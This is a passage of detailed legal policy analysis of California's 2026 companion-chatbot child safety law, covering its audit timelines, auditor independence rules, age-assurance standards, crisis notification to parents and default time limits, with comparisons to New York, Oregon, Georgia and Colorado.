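A weakness of this arrangement is that officials will decide whether there is cause to read the report partly from a summary written by the company under investigation. The Attorney General must also open a public complaints channel by January 1, 2028, and a run of complaints about one chatbot could give officials cause. Parents, however, will see only what the company chooses to call a high-level summary, and the results are the only content the statute requires in it.

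### Dates for three firms

An operator's first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes the chatbot public, whichever is later. A chatbot launched in May 2028 can run for several months without an audit, while one launched in 2030 needs an audit before launch. Further audits are due every two years. The operator must also commission an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

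The table assumes that each firm already offers a chatbot in 2027 and that its revenue stays the same.

| | $600 million in revenue, admits children | $400 million in revenue, admits children | Bars children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot, from July 1, 2027 | The same | None |
| First audit | By January 1, 2029 | None until the exemption ends on January 1, 2032 | None |
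| Next audit | Within two years, or before a riskier update | Two years after its first | None |
| What it must publish | Child safety policy and audit summaries | Child safety policy; audit summaries once audits start | Description of its age assurance |

If the $600 million firm receives its report on December 15, 2028, the Attorney General should have a summary around the end of January, and the public summary is due by March 15, 2029. By then the conduct rules will have been in force for more than 20 months.

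The statute sets no new deadline for the $400 million firm once its exemption ends. The original deadline will have passed three years earlier, so on a literal reading the firm needs a completed audit on January 1, 2032. A cautious company would commission one in 2031. A growing firm could face the same problem sooner, because the exemption depends on gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2029, it loses the exemption on January 1, 2030, a year after the deadline. A court or the Attorney General would probably allow some time, but the statute doesn't provide any.

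The threshold is based on a company's revenue, regardless of how many children use its chatbot. A start-up with five million teenage users and $50 million in revenue is exempt, while a supermarket chain with a little-used recipe companion might not be. The clause also refers only to the operator's revenue, not that of its parent company or affiliates, so a large group could try to run its chatbot through a subsidiary with less than $500 million in revenue.

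If a firm bars children, as Anthropic does, no auditor will check whether its age assurance keeps them out. A 15-year-old who gets past it uses a chatbot that has had neither a risk assessment nor an audit under this law.

### AB 1405 and the two versions of section 21814

Adam's Law has two versions of section 21814, which covers audits. The first applies only if another bill, AB 1405, fails to become law, and the second only if AB 1405 "is chaptered and takes effect on or before January 1, 2027". Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, a day before he signed Adam's Law, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes. California bills normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so the second version should apply.

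The condition concerns when AB 1405 takes effect, which is January 1, 2027, even though some of its provisions have later dates. An operator might object that the act's main duties don't start until 2029. But if that objection succeeded, California would have passed an audit law that requires no audit, because the first version can't apply now that AB 1405 has been chaptered.

The choice between the versions mainly affects the auditor's independence. The first version requires an external, competent auditor who is free from the operator's influence. It bars the auditor and operator from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. The report must disclose conflicts of interest, name the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature under penalty of perjury. The second version drops all of these requirements, although the official digest at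 the top of the act still mentions the perjury signature.

AB 1405 is meant to fill this gap. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, run by California's Government Operations Agency, and requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register. Some of its rules are better than the ones they replace. Registered auditors may not audit their own work, and nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An auditing firm can't assign someone who, within the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The audit report must describe the audit's limitations and, where appropriate, suggest a remedy for each deficiency. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry, and the bill protects auditors' employees from retaliation for reporting misconduct.

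Other rules are looser. The auditor signs a statement that the audit followed the rules, but not under penalty of perjury. A financial interest disqualifies an auditor only if it "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence, whereas the unused version bans any financial interest. AB 1405 also doesn't mention payment tied to results, although such payment would be hard to reconcile with its general duty of independence.

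The act treats licensed accountants as meeting its requirements on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had argued that its members' practice already covered this kind of work. The exemption isn't necessarily a weakness, because accountants' existing rules on independence are detailed, but checking balance sheets is poor preparation for judging whether a chatbot's suicide safeguards work.

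A more serious problem is that AB 1405's independence rules may not cover the first child safety audits. The rules bind only registered auditors, and registration does not become compulsory until January 1, 2029, which is also the agency's deadline for opening the registry. The first audits are due the same day, so large operators will have to commission them in 2028, before any auditor has to register.

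From 2029, AB 1405 forbids a consulting firm from auditing parental controls that it designed for a company the year before. In 2028, the only obstacle is the phrase "independent third-party auditor" in Adam's Law's definition of the audit, and the company would say that a separate firm satisfies it. The legislature had good rules for 2028 in the first version but ended them too early. The agency could reduce the damage by opening the registry early and encouraging auditors to join.

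CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 813, at the same time as Adam's Law. SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. A state that copied only Adam's Law would lack this framework. It would do better to copy the version of section 21814 that California isn't using, because that version has its own independence rules and needs no registry.

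### How the audit shrank

The audit in SB 1119 builds on the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot initiative that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in January. The initiative would have required independent audits and "the submission of such reports to the state". The enacted law requires less on that point than the initiative would have.

The successive drafts that CalMatters (2026) reproduces on its page for SB 1119 show how the scheme changed.

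| | June draft | Summer draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 180 days after the Attorney General adopts rules, themselves due by January 1, 2028 | By July 1, 2027 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Repeat | Every year | Every two years, and before any substantial modification | Every two years, and before a substantial modification that the operator's assessment shows to be riskier |
| Auditor | Certified by the Attorney General | External and competent, with no financial ties | Independent third party; registered from 2029 |
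| Question for the auditor | Does the operator comply? | Has it "substantially complied"? | Has it established and followed policies for complying? |
| Full report | To the Attorney General, confidential | To the Attorney General, with a redacted copy online | Kept by the operator; to the Attorney General only for cause |
| Access for researchers | Yes, under conditions | Yes, under conditions | None |
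| Yearly public report by the Attorney General | Yes | No | No |
| Exemption for smaller operators | None | None | Under $500 million in revenue, until 2032 |

The last round of amendments, which also narrowed families' right to sue, weakened the audit scheme most. The summer draft had strengthened parts of it, setting an earlier date for the first audit and adding a requirement that would have put most of each report online.

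The change to the auditor's question matters because a company can have a sensible policy on romantic role-play, follow it, and still sell a chatbot that flirts with 13-year-olds because the policy doesn't work. An auditor asked whether the company complies with the law would have to address that failure, while one asked about the company's policies could describe the testing without addressing it, unless the failure amounted to a material deviation from the law.

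Money may explain part of the retreat. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the April draft, projected "significant" one-time costs for writing the audit rules and "major" yearly costs for the Attorney General's public report. Legislators later removed both requirements. The agency that will run the registry estimated that a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). AB 1405 allows the agency to recover its costs through registration fees.

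### Too costly, or too weak?

*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the July hearing, summarizes business groups' objections to the audit. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the audits burdensome and ineffective. It said similar requirements in Europe were expensive and led to "a continuous loop of auditing". TechNet, a trade association, said outside audits expose sensitive technical information and don't necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. It also noted that legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 the year before. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies.

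In the committee's account, none of these groups put a figure on the cost. One audit every two years is unlikely to be a heavy burden on a company with $500 million in revenue, especially as a single audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots. The start-ups had a much stronger complaint, since an audit costs a small firm a larger share of its income, and the legislature responded with the exemption.

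TechNet is partly right about internal testing. A company's own engineers know the system better than outside auditors do and can test it every day. But an outside audit is still useful, mainly because those engineers work for people who want to release the product, and parents can't tell a rigorous internal team from a token one.

Child advocates wanted a stronger bill, though the July analysis records few complaints from them about the audit itself. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said the parallel Assembly bill did not go far enough, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*. By the July hearing, it was offering to support SB 1119 if lawmakers borrowed from New York's bill. One privacy group, Oakland Privacy, recommended audits every two years instead of every year. So the longer interval wasn't simply a concession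 to industry, and it may do little harm if the extra audit before a risky update works as intended.

That extra audit is doubtful because it depends on the operator's own assessment. A company that concludes a new model is no riskier than the old one avoids the expense of an audit and a delay to its launch. An auditor might notice a pattern of convenient conclusions at the next regular audit, but by then children could have been using the model for almost two years.

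The final text is best judged against what officials in other states have requested. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about harmful chatbot conversations, many of them with children. They asked the companies to accept independent audits "reviewable by state and federal regulators", share regular child safety assessments with regulators, and let outside researchers test systems before release and publish their findings without company approval. California's final text makes an audit mandatory, which a letter cannot do. But it lets regulators see a full report only for cause, gives them no routine access to risk assessments, and provides nothing for outside researchers. Attorneys general who want a similar law in their own states therefore have reason to ask their legislatures for the summer draft instead.

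The exemption may be the larger loss, because it will leave most apps built around romance and role-play unaudited until 2032. The Senate Committee on Appropriations cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide, and few of them can have half a billion dollars in revenue. Until then, the audits will mostly examine the big general assistants, which have the most users and include ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case.

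### What the other states require

New York, Oregon and Georgia have no equivalent of the child safety audit or the risk assessment. New York can more easily do without them, because an investigator there may need only a transcript of banned output.

The omission matters more in Oregon and Georgia, where operators must take "reasonable measures" but don't have to write a risk assessment. A prosecutor or family there would have to reconstruct what a company did from internal emails and test results, if those survive. In California, the company must already have recorded the risks it found and what it did about them. A thin or missing assessment would itself be a violation, which is easier to prove than an unreasonable design.

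New Jersey's Kids Code doesn't help here, since stand-alone chatbots fall outside it.

Adam's Law does not change a separate California reporting requirement under SB 243. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue must report too, so this will be the only regular outside scrutiny of many smaller chatbots.

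If a second state also required an audit, large companies might not have to pay for two. California accepts an audit performed under another law if its scope is substantially similar. A state that closely copied California's law could likewise accept California's audit, so companies' cost per state would fall as more states joined. A state with a quite different checklist would lose that advantage.

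### Evidence from New York City

No state has yet completed a round of chatbot audits, so the closest evidence comes from audits of hiring tools. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered, and one that decides it doesn't can lawfully publish nothing. Nearly all the published audits showed results better than the usual warning threshold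 for discrimination, perhaps because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

Enforcement didn't make up for this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Adam's Law mostly avoids New York City's problem of employers deciding whether the law covers their own software. A company's revenue is much harder to dispute than an employer's opinion of its software, and the companies above the threshold are few and well known, so the Attorney General will notice if OpenAI doesn't submit its summary. But the law also requires an audit before a risky update, and there the company still decides whether the requirement applies.

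These studies measured whether employers obeyed the audit rule, so they can't show whether audits made hiring fairer. Similarly, the summaries of California's audits, due in early 2029, won't show whether the audits made chatbots safer for children unless the auditors report how the chatbots behaved as well as what the companies' policies were.

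## How must a company find out that a user is a child?

From January 1, 2027, California's Adam's Law requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. New York and Colorado also require age checks. In Oregon and Georgia, protections for children start only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a child. Age checks affect adults too, because a company can't identify the children without checking everyone.

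### Checking ages or protecting everyone

An operator could avoid asking users to prove their age by giving everyone the children's version, with its crisis protocol, default settings, conduct rules, and limits on advertising and data. The chaptered text on GovBuddy's page contains one exception, which lets an operator change the default settings for a user it actually knows is an adult. Other adults would get the children's time limits and have no parent who could lift them.

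The exception covers only the defaults, so even a known adult would get a chatbot that avoids romance. That would be acceptable for a homework helper but not for an app that sells romantic role-play, and a general assistant would lose adults who use it all day at work. An operator with a phone app will also receive most users' ages under another California law, even if it doesn't want them. Protecting everyone is therefore a realistic choice mainly for chatbots that run only on the web.

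This option may also weaken the law's oversight. Most of Adam's Law applies only to an operator that "allows child users once age has been determined". A company that protects everyone never determines anyone's age, so it could argue that it doesn't need a risk assessment or a child safety audit. A court might well reject that argument, because the company plainly allows children. Another state could avoid the problem by omitting "once age has been determined".

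### The age signal

The Digital Age Assurance Act, which California enacted in 2025, will supply the ages. Newsom signed amendments to it on the same day as Adam's Law, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces them. The system works like this:

1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the birth date or age of the device's main user.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
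3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. From then on, the law treats the developer as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

That knowledge extends to the developer's website when the user has an account that works in both places. The developer must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless it has "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong, such as a different birth date that a parent entered for a child's subaccount. The developer may not prompt the user to change the age.

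Nobody verifies the age that a person enters when setting up a device. The act assumes that this person is an adult, since it defines an "account holder" as an adult or the parent of a child user. But a 15-year-old who sets up her own phone can enter a birth date in 1990, and every app she downloads will receive the signal for an adult. A developer that tries in good faith to comply isn't liable for an erroneous signal. A boy using his mother's tablet will also usually be identified as an adult, and the act doesn't impose liability when a child borrows a device whose main user is someone else.

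Some devices will not send an age signal. The act exempts operating systems that anyone may copy and modify, which covers most versions of Linux. Operating system providers have until July 1, 2027, to offer a way to enter an age on phones and computers set up before 2027. Developers have the same deadline to request signals for many apps that users had already downloaded. Adam's Law's age rule starts six months earlier and holds operators to a more demanding standard for users without a signal.

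Websites are the most important gap. In April, the title of *AB 1856* still covered "software applications and online services" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). In July, Alajaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, thanked legislators for removing language that would have forced browsers and websites to use the signal. A website can still learn a user's age bracket through an account shared with an app, but not from the browser.

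### What an operator must do without a signal

If an operator can't get a user's age from the signal, Adam's Law requires it to "rely on the age determination" made under SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. But nobody will have made such a determination for a stand-alone chatbot with no social media feed. Eichen and Leong read the clause as borrowing SB 976's standard, which requires an operator to have reasonable grounds for concluding that a user is an adult. This is the only reading that lets the clause apply to stand-alone chatbots.

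The Attorney General must adopt regulations explaining that standard by January 1, 2027. In late November, the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) still listed them as proposed. The department, which the Attorney General heads, was reviewing public comments, and the Office of Administrative Law had yet to examine the rules. That office has 30 working days to do so, so even if it received them at the end of November, its review could last until mid-January. Operators may therefore have to start making "reasonable" determinations with only a draft to guide them.

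The table combines Eichen and Leong's summary of the draft with the explanations in the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*.

| Evidence of age | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Estimate from a user's face | Accepted, if the operator guards against photos, recorded videos and altered images |
| Government identification | Accepted, but not as the only option |
| Cryptographic proof that someone is an adult, without other personal details | Accepted |
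| Another method that meets the international standard for age assurance | May be accepted |
| User's own statement that he is an adult | Rejected |
| Terms of service that exclude children | Rejected |
| Payment method that children can also use | Rejected |
| Any check with an inconclusive result | Does not establish that the user is an adult |

A method must also be "reasonably effective" at identifying children, give consistent results and be testable. The department's explanation mentions no minimum accuracy, but the department expects operators to consider everything they already know about a user, including information they use for marketing. For example, if a company's advertising system has labeled a girl a "high school student", the company would have trouble defending a face scan that estimates her age as 22.

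The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) adds that operators must offer an appeal to users whom they wrongly class as children. An operator that determines a user is a child must apply that result on its website as well as in its app. The department expects age assurance to cost operators with the largest user bases an average of $82,707 in the first year, a small sum for OpenAI but not for a two-person start-up. The department concedes that smaller operators without existing systems may face relatively greater costs, at least at first.

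One provision of the draft conflicts with Adam's Law. SB 976 lets operators use age data to comply with that act "or with another applicable law", but the draft allows its use only for SB 976. The nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum (2026) warned that operators might have to check the same person again for each law. Adam's Law would require a social network with a built-in chatbot to rely on the age determination, but the draft would forbid it to use the data for the chatbot. The company would have a good defence because a statute prevails over a regulation, but the Attorney General could avoid the dispute by adding the phrase from SB 976 to the draft.

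Oddly, the California system treats a typed birth date differently depending on where the user enters it. The department rejects users' own statements of their age because studies it reviewed found them inaccurate. Yet if a user gives the same false date to an operating system, the draft accepts the resulting signal as actual knowledge that the user is an adult. The best defence of this distinction is that a parent often sets up a child's phone and has no reason to lie about the child's age, but that doesn't apply to teenagers who set up their own phones.

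### A 15-year-old in an app and in a browser

Suppose in autumn 2027 a father gives his 15-year-old daughter a new phone and enters her real birth date. She downloads a chatbot app, which requests her age signal and receives "13 to 15". The operator then counts as knowing that she is a child. It must keep her out or, if it admits children, apply the conduct rules, the time limits and the other protections. Typing a false age into the app won't change this, because the signal outweighs it. If she later logs into the same account on the chatbot's website, the operator still counts as knowing her age range.

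That evening she opens the website on an old laptop without logging in. The browser sends no age bracket, and no account links her to the phone. An operator that has chosen to check ages now needs another way to find out whether she is an adult. It could offer a face scan, with an identity document as an alternative. If she refuses both, or the scan is inconclusive, the operator has not reasonably determined that she is an adult, and it is safest to give her the children's version or turn her away.

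If the scan wrongly classes her as an adult, she gets the adult version. The operator would have a defence if its method was reasonable and nothing else it knew suggested she was a child. The operator couldn't easily save the result for her next visit, because she has no account to attach it to and the draft requires the data to be deleted once it has served its purpose. A company might prefer to give the children's version to everyone without an account and the adult version only to people who log in.

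Even then, the daily limit would be hard to enforce. A website can track the two hours with a cookie, a small file in the browser, but the girl can delete the cookie or open a private window. The law's rules on what a chatbot may say work much better for anonymous users, because the chatbot can follow them without recognising the user.

The face scan also gives an operator less information than the signal does. Adam's Law treats 16- and 17-year-olds differently from younger children in its rules on memory, and it gives parents the right to disable access only if the child is under 16. Under the standard borrowed from SB 976, an operator has to determine only whether the user is an adult. An operator that knows only that a user is under 18 would do best to apply the stricter rules.

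### How often would an age check be wrong?

Estimating age from a face is hardest near 18, because most people look much the same at 17 and 19. In comments to the California department, EFF (2025) cited independent accuracy data from tests of face estimation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and from a trial of age assurance that the Australian government published in August 2025. Accuracy can also vary between demographic groups, and the draft requires operators to take reasonable measures against known differences.

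The calculation in the table shows why no cut-off removes the problem. It gives the number of mistakes per 100,000 people of each exact age, depending on how old someone must look to pass as an adult. The calculation assumes that a system's estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age, with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within three years of the truth. The three-year figure is illustrative, not a measurement of any product.

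| True age | Mistake | Must look 18 | Must look 21 | Must look 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Passes as an adult | 15,900 | 2,300 | 40 |
| 17 | Passes as an adult | 36,900 | 9,100 | 400 |
| 19 | Fails to pass as an adult | 36,900 | 74,800 | 97,700 |
| 25 | Fails to pass as an adult | 1,000 | 9,100 | 50,000 |

If the cut-off were an estimated age of 18, more than a third of 17-year-olds would get the adult version. Raising it to 25 would keep nearly all of them out of that version, but nearly every 19-year-old would have to prove their age another way, probably with an identity document. A more accurate system would reduce these numbers. But if its estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, someone who turns 18 today would still have an even chance of being judged under 18.

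The proportion of users who are children also affects who is misclassified. If a chatbot has 100,000 users, 10,000 of them children, and its age check is wrong 5% of the time for both children and adults, it would give 500 children the adult version and 4,500 adults the children's version. Most of the people with reason to complain would therefore be adults.

Treating a child as an adult is the more serious mistake, because the child loses every protection that depends on age. An adult who gets the children's version faces time limits and can appeal. That is a good reason to accept more mistakes about adults, but the public should be able to see how many there are. The draft requires operators to publish a figure for how well their method identifies children, but a system that classed everyone as a child would get a perfect score. The department's explanation mentions no matching figure for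 adults.

Checks of identity documents can fail too. A parent told the Future of Privacy Forum that children get around parental consent checks by making up birthdays and "finding wallets around the house for their parents' IDs". A child could also use a parent's ID to pass as an adult, unless the operator compared the photo on it with the user's face.

### New York and Colorado also require checks

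New York's ban also protects users whose age the operator has not established. To lift the ban for an adult, an operator must establish the user's age by methods permitted under article 45 of the state's General Business Law and its regulations. Article 45 contains New York's law on addictive social media feeds. California and New York, the two largest states with such chatbot laws, have therefore both borrowed their age standards from social media laws.

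The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) also sets an interim standard for any period when the relevant regulations are not in effect. The operator must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. It can accept a user's own statement only if the user claims to be a child. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or "allows a covered user to maintain anonymity as to the operator". It may use the information only to determine age, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless New York or federal law requires otherwise.

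California's age signal fits this standard badly. A signal that a user is under 18 should be enough in New York, since a user's own statement would be. But if a 19-year-old set up his own phone, the signal that he is an adult rests on his own statement, which the interim standard doesn't accept. It is less clear whether the standard accepts an age entered by a parent, because that isn't the user's statement. A company that wanted one age check for both states would have to use something stronger than the signal before giving adults the full version.

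New York's text also has a drafting problem. It requires the operator to determine that the user is not a "covered minor", but defines a covered minor as a user the operator has "actual knowledge" is a child. Read literally, the text would require an operator to determine only that it lacked such knowledge. A court would probably reject this reading, because the interim standard calls for determining the user's "minor or adult status". Still, a state that copied the law should correct the definition.

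Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong, while California's rule applies only to companion chatbots. The Colorado Attorney General issued draft rules in August, and the two lawyers concluded that largely the same estimation techniques would satisfy both states. A company could therefore use much of the same software in both, which is better evidence of an emerging common standard than similar wording in the statutes would be. But both sets of rules were still drafts when the lawyers compared them.

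### Oregon and Georgia wait for knowledge

SB 243, California's older chatbot law, uses the weakest form of knowledge trigger, applying its extra protections to "a user the operator knows is a minor". Adam's Law deletes those provisions, so California is abandoning knowledge triggers for chatbots just as Oregon and Georgia are about to start using them.

| State | What brings in the protections for children | Must the operator check every user's age? |
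|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (until January 1, 2027) | The operator "knows" that the user is a child | No |
| Oregon | The operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a child | No |
| Georgia | The operator knows or should have known that the user is a child | No |
| New York | The operator has not determined by a permitted method that the user is an adult | Yes, before offering any banned feature |
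| California, Adam's Law | The operator determines that the user is a child, or protects everyone | Yes, unless it protects everyone |
| Colorado | The operator must estimate users' ages | Yes |

New Jersey doesn't appear in the table because its Kids Code does not cover stand-alone chatbots.

The differences between the triggers could decide a case. Suppose a boy tells a companion app that his ninth-grade teacher humiliated him. Under SB 243, the company could argue that it didn't know he was a child because no employee read the message. In Oregon, the message gives the company reason to believe that he is a child. Georgia's "should have known" wording may go further. American courts often read that phrase to cover facts that a careful person would have discovered, so a family could argue that a careful company would have looked for signs of children among its users. A Georgia court might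 not go that far, and the phrase doesn't specify what kind of search would be enough.

### Privacy and the temptation not to know

Opponents of age checks object that a rule meant for children makes adults give up privacy. Alajaji stated EFF's position: "No one should have to provide or verify their age to access the internet." EFF also doubts that the Digital Age Assurance Act is constitutional. EFF's comments on SB 976 add that many people have no current identification, including undocumented immigrants who can't obtain a state document. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that age checks encourage people to hand over identity documents and biometric data that thieves could steal. The law firm Kelley Drye's guide, *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, cites a breach at the chat platform Discord as an example of the security risks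 of age checks on individual sites.

California's draft addresses some of these objections. An operator can't require government identification, must collect as little data as possible and must delete it promptly. These rules would limit the damage from a breach if companies obey them, but a face scan is intrusive even if the company deletes it immediately. Privacy groups also disagree among themselves. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) has publicly supported SB 976 and filed briefs on the Attorney General's side at every stage of the litigation over it.

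Supporters can also reply that adults may stay anonymous if they accept the children's version. That works only if the operator offers one, and those adults would get a more limited chatbot. A woman who wants to ask about an illness she is hiding from her family may be especially reluctant to show her face or a document. But the children's version would have to avoid attempting a diagnosis, and it would stop after an hour.

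EFF's success in removing browsers from the age signal has worsened this problem for chatbots. A signal passed on by the browser would have revealed to the operator only that the user was an adult. Without it, an adult who wants the full version without logging in may have to undergo a much more revealing check. EFF's position is consistent, because it opposes both systems, and a signal available to every website would have revealed to many more companies which visitors were children. But a legislature that has already decided to require age checks should prefer the signal to a face scan wherever the signal works.

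Knowledge triggers avoid most of these drawbacks, since most adults never have to prove their age. But they give a company a reason not to find out whether a user is a child. An operator that never asks for a birth date and never analyses its chats for signs of age has fewer duties than a competitor that does both. The California department makes a similar point about age checks, saying that letting operators ignore signs that a user may be a child would undermine the purpose of SB 976.

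Defenders of Oregon's and Georgia's laws could answer that "reason to believe" and "should have known" already cover deliberate ignorance, because a company can't escape liability by refusing to read messages in which users mention their school. That works for a child who talks about ninth grade, but it does little for one who never mentions school or age. It also leaves a family or prosecutor to prove after the harm what the company had reason to know, while California makes the company determine in advance whether a user is a child.

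The age signal could narrow the gap between these approaches without new legislation. If Apple and Google sent it to apps nationwide, a chatbot operator that received "13 to 15" for a user in Oregon or Georgia would have reason to know that the user was a child, and that state's protections would apply. California's law doesn't require signals for users in other states, so Apple and Google would have to choose to send them.

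## When must a parent be told, and what can a parent control?

None of the five states requires an operator to warn a parent before a suicidal child comes to harm. California comes closest, but it lets the operator either notify a parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. New York, Oregon and Georgia require crisis referrals but no notice to parents, and New Jersey's Kids Code doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots. California goes much further on everyday use, with time limits that only a parent can lift.

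### California's either-or rule

From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must have a documented crisis protocol. Under the chaptered text on GovBuddy's page, the protocol must include timely support that clearly refers a child to a suicide hotline, a crisis text line or a similar service. If the operator determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

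- notify a parent as soon as practicable, if the child has a linked account;
- give the child streamlined access to 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent, for example through a button that places the call.

The words "at least one" make telling a parent optional, and Eichen and Leong read the rule the same way. A mother might link her account to her son's so that she'll be warned, but the operator could lawfully show him a call button and never contact her. If no parent has linked an account, the operator can comply only by showing the button.

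The law allows an operator to notify a parent only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child. Suppose a boy writes that he wants to die because his father beats him, and the father holds the linked account. The operator should use the call button instead. But the law doesn't specify how an operator should judge the danger, or require a person to read the conversation. Software that recognises a suicide plan could easily miss the danger from the father if the boy mentioned the beatings three weeks earlier.

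An operator that notifies a parent must also tell the child. The statute doesn't set the order, so the child could find out about the message before the parent sees it. Some children would be relieved and others would panic, so a careful company would offer the crisis line when it tells the child.

Companies must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may hear about "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being", which covers much more than an imminent threat of suicide. This requirement applies even to a company that always chooses the call button. Children using that company's chatbot would have a reason to keep quiet, even though their parents would get no warning.

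The rule depends on what the operator "determines", but Adam's Law doesn't expressly require the operator to look for threats. Oregon, Georgia and New York all require some method of detecting suicidal statements. A court could probably infer a similar duty from California's requirement to refer users in crisis, since an operator has to notice a crisis before it can refer the user. A state copying the law should still state the duty explicitly.

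### After a death or serious self-harm

Section 21812.5 requires an operator that knows a child user has died or seriously self-harmed to notify a parent as soon as practicable, unless it already sent a warning. The operator can't offer a call button instead of notifying the parent, and the duty applies even without a linked account. However, it applies only "if practicable", and an operator may have no way to reach a parent who never signed up.

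The operator must also keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, in an exportable form, for at least three years. It can't delete the child's account during that time. The section preserves parents' right to request their child's personal information under California's privacy law. For a family in the Raines' position, those conversations could be the best evidence of what happened, although families can't sue over a breach of this section itself.

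The drafting is poor in places. The duty to notify parents arises when the operator knows of the death or self-harm "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". If that phrase describes how the operator found out, a company that reads about a death in a newspaper has no duty, and the child's chats are unlikely to reveal that she has died. If it describes what caused the death or self-harm, a company that notifies the parents comes close to admitting that its chatbot was to blame. Deleting the phrase would solve both problems.

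The preservation rule also gives companies a reason to prefer the call button. A company that notifies a parent of a threat must keep the transcripts for three years, and they could later be used against it in court. If it shows the child the button instead, this section doesn't require it to keep them unless it learns of actual harm, though other rules on evidence may still apply.

There is no exception for dangerous parents here either. If the boy with the violent father survives a suicide attempt, the operator must notify "a parent". It could choose his mother if it knew how to reach her. Otherwise, to avoid telling the father, it would have to argue that contacting him isn't "practicable", which stretches the meaning of the word.

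New Jersey may make record-keeping harder for companies that operate in both states. Its pending bill A5607 would generally bar companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years, according to Giella. Unless the final bill contained an exception for safety records, a company would need to know which state's rule applied to each conversation.

### Settings that only a parent can change

The four defaults are no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, a one-hour limit per session and a two-hour limit per day. The daily limit covers all of an operator's companion chatbots combined.

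The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can reopen saved conversations if the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The operator can also turn full memory on by default for this age group if it has effective safeguards, such as preventing the chatbot from returning to topics it has identified as risky.

A parent with a linked account can adjust every default. A father could, for example, raise the two-hour daily limit to six hours. But he can't waive the rules on what the chatbot may say, so he couldn't authorise a romantic chatbot for his daughter. When she turns 16, he loses the right to shut off her access completely. If "adjust" includes lowering the daily limit, he could still cut it to a few minutes, which would have almost the same effect.

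If no parent account is linked, nobody can change the defaults. This is hard on a 17-year-old whose parents are absent or refuse to create an account, because she gets only two hours a day even if she needs the chatbot for a school project. But the rule also gives teenagers a reason to ask a parent to link an account, and the operator can then contact that parent in a crisis. No other incentive in the law is likely to produce as many linked accounts. However, the statute sets no procedure for proving that the linked adult is a parent, so a teenager might be able to link an older cousin instead.

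Children will find other ways around the limits. The statute doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session begins, and a child who has used up two hours with one company's chatbot can open another's. Operators must also promote parental controls through reminders, updates and tutorials. But a company usually has no address for the parent until an account is linked, so the reminder may have to go through the child.

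### What the other four states require

New York has put its crisis rule and its new ban on unsafe features in separate laws. Since November 5, 2025, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) has required "AI companions" to include a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to a crisis service. As Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, this law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation. The 2026 ban covers almost any chatbot but doesn't require crisis referrals. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could therefore be banned from facilitating suicide but not required to show a child a crisis number.

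The New York State Senate's 2026 text also gives parents no controls. Parents cannot turn a banned feature back on, because the legislature chose to change the product rather than ask them to supervise it.

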